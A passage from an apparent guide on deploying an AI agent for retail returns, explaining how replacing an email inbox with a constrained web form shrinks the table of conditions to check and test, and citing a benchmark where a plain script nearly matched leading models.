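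Even when nobody installs anything, somebody has to keep the conditions table current by reading the provider's notices, watching the clerk's queue and asking the lawyer about returns. A small shop may not manage all of this, and a long table that nobody has checked since June could be worse than a short one, because an auditor might assume it is still accurate.

### When settings do most of the work

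The retailer can shorten the conditions table by limiting what the agent can receive and do. Suppose it replaces the inbox with a web form. A customer logs in, picks one of their own orders from a list and chooses one of four reasons for the return. The harness finds the order and can refund only the recorded price, and only to the original card. No free text or attachments reach the model.

The rows for senders, authors and attachments would then be almost unnecessary. Another company's agent could fill in the form, but it could only choose from the same menus as a person. With four reasons, three payment methods, one parcel or several, and orders inside or outside the return period, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 kinds of claim. The retailer could test each one ten times in an afternoon.

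In this set-up the harness makes most of the decisions, and the model may contribute very little. Zhang and colleagues found this on their own benchmark, where agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable service and the harness handled retries, duplicates and submission. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models. A retailer whose conditions table has become this short should check whether an ordinary program could do the job. The retailer would still have to keep the rows for the order database, the payment service and the return law, because the program would depend on all three.
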